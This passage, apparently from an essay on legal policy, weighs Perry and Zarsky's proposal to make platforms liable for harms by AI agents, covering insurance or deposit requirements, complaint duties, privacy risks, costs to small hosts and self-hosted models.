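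Identifying the operator also doesn't help if the operator cannot pay. Perry and Zarsky admit that a platform could escape liability by naming someone who cannot pay, but they consider this a minor problem because the harm from an anonymous statement is usually small. They may be right about most online insults, but not about the $100,000 harms in the example. Perry and Zarsky suggest extending the platform's liability in cases where speakers normally can't pay.

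One option is to make the platform liable unless the operator it names has insurance or a deposit. Platforms would then have a reason to ask operators for proof of either. This would shut out many hobbyists, so it makes most sense for agents that contact strangers or publish about named people.

Any such rule should come with a duty to act on complaints, because identifying the person responsible does not remove a false post. To limit over-removal, the law could keep protecting a platform that leaves a post up, provided an identified human has read the complaint and stands by the post. The law could also make anyone who complains dishonestly pay the platform's costs.

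### Privacy, small hosts and self-hosted models

Perry and Zarsky accept that collecting names threatens privacy and anonymous speech, but they think secure storage and court supervision can solve this. That seems overconfident given the data theft in South Korea. Even if the duty covered only accounts that publish without human approval, a cautious platform might demand identification from everyone if it couldn't tell which accounts those were.

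The rule would also favour large companies. Suppose handling complaints and verifying names costs any host at least $100,000 a year in staff and legal advice. That is 10 cents per account for a host with a million accounts, but $100 per account for a host with a thousand, which is more than the $60 it earns from each. Europe's 2018 privacy law had an effect of this kind. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, found that websites initially cut the number of outside technology suppliers they used by 15%, and that the supplier market became 17% more concentrated. An exemption would protect small hosts, but operators who want to hide would then know to use them.

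Making only model companies liable would encourage operators to switch to self-hosted models, which may have weaker safeguards. Platform liability is harder to avoid this way, because even a self-hosted agent has to publish somewhere, and far fewer people would see its posts on an operator's home computer than on a popular site. But an agent that breaks into other people's computers does not need an audience, so if it runs on its operator's own hardware with a self-hosted model, the victim may have no platform or model company to sue.
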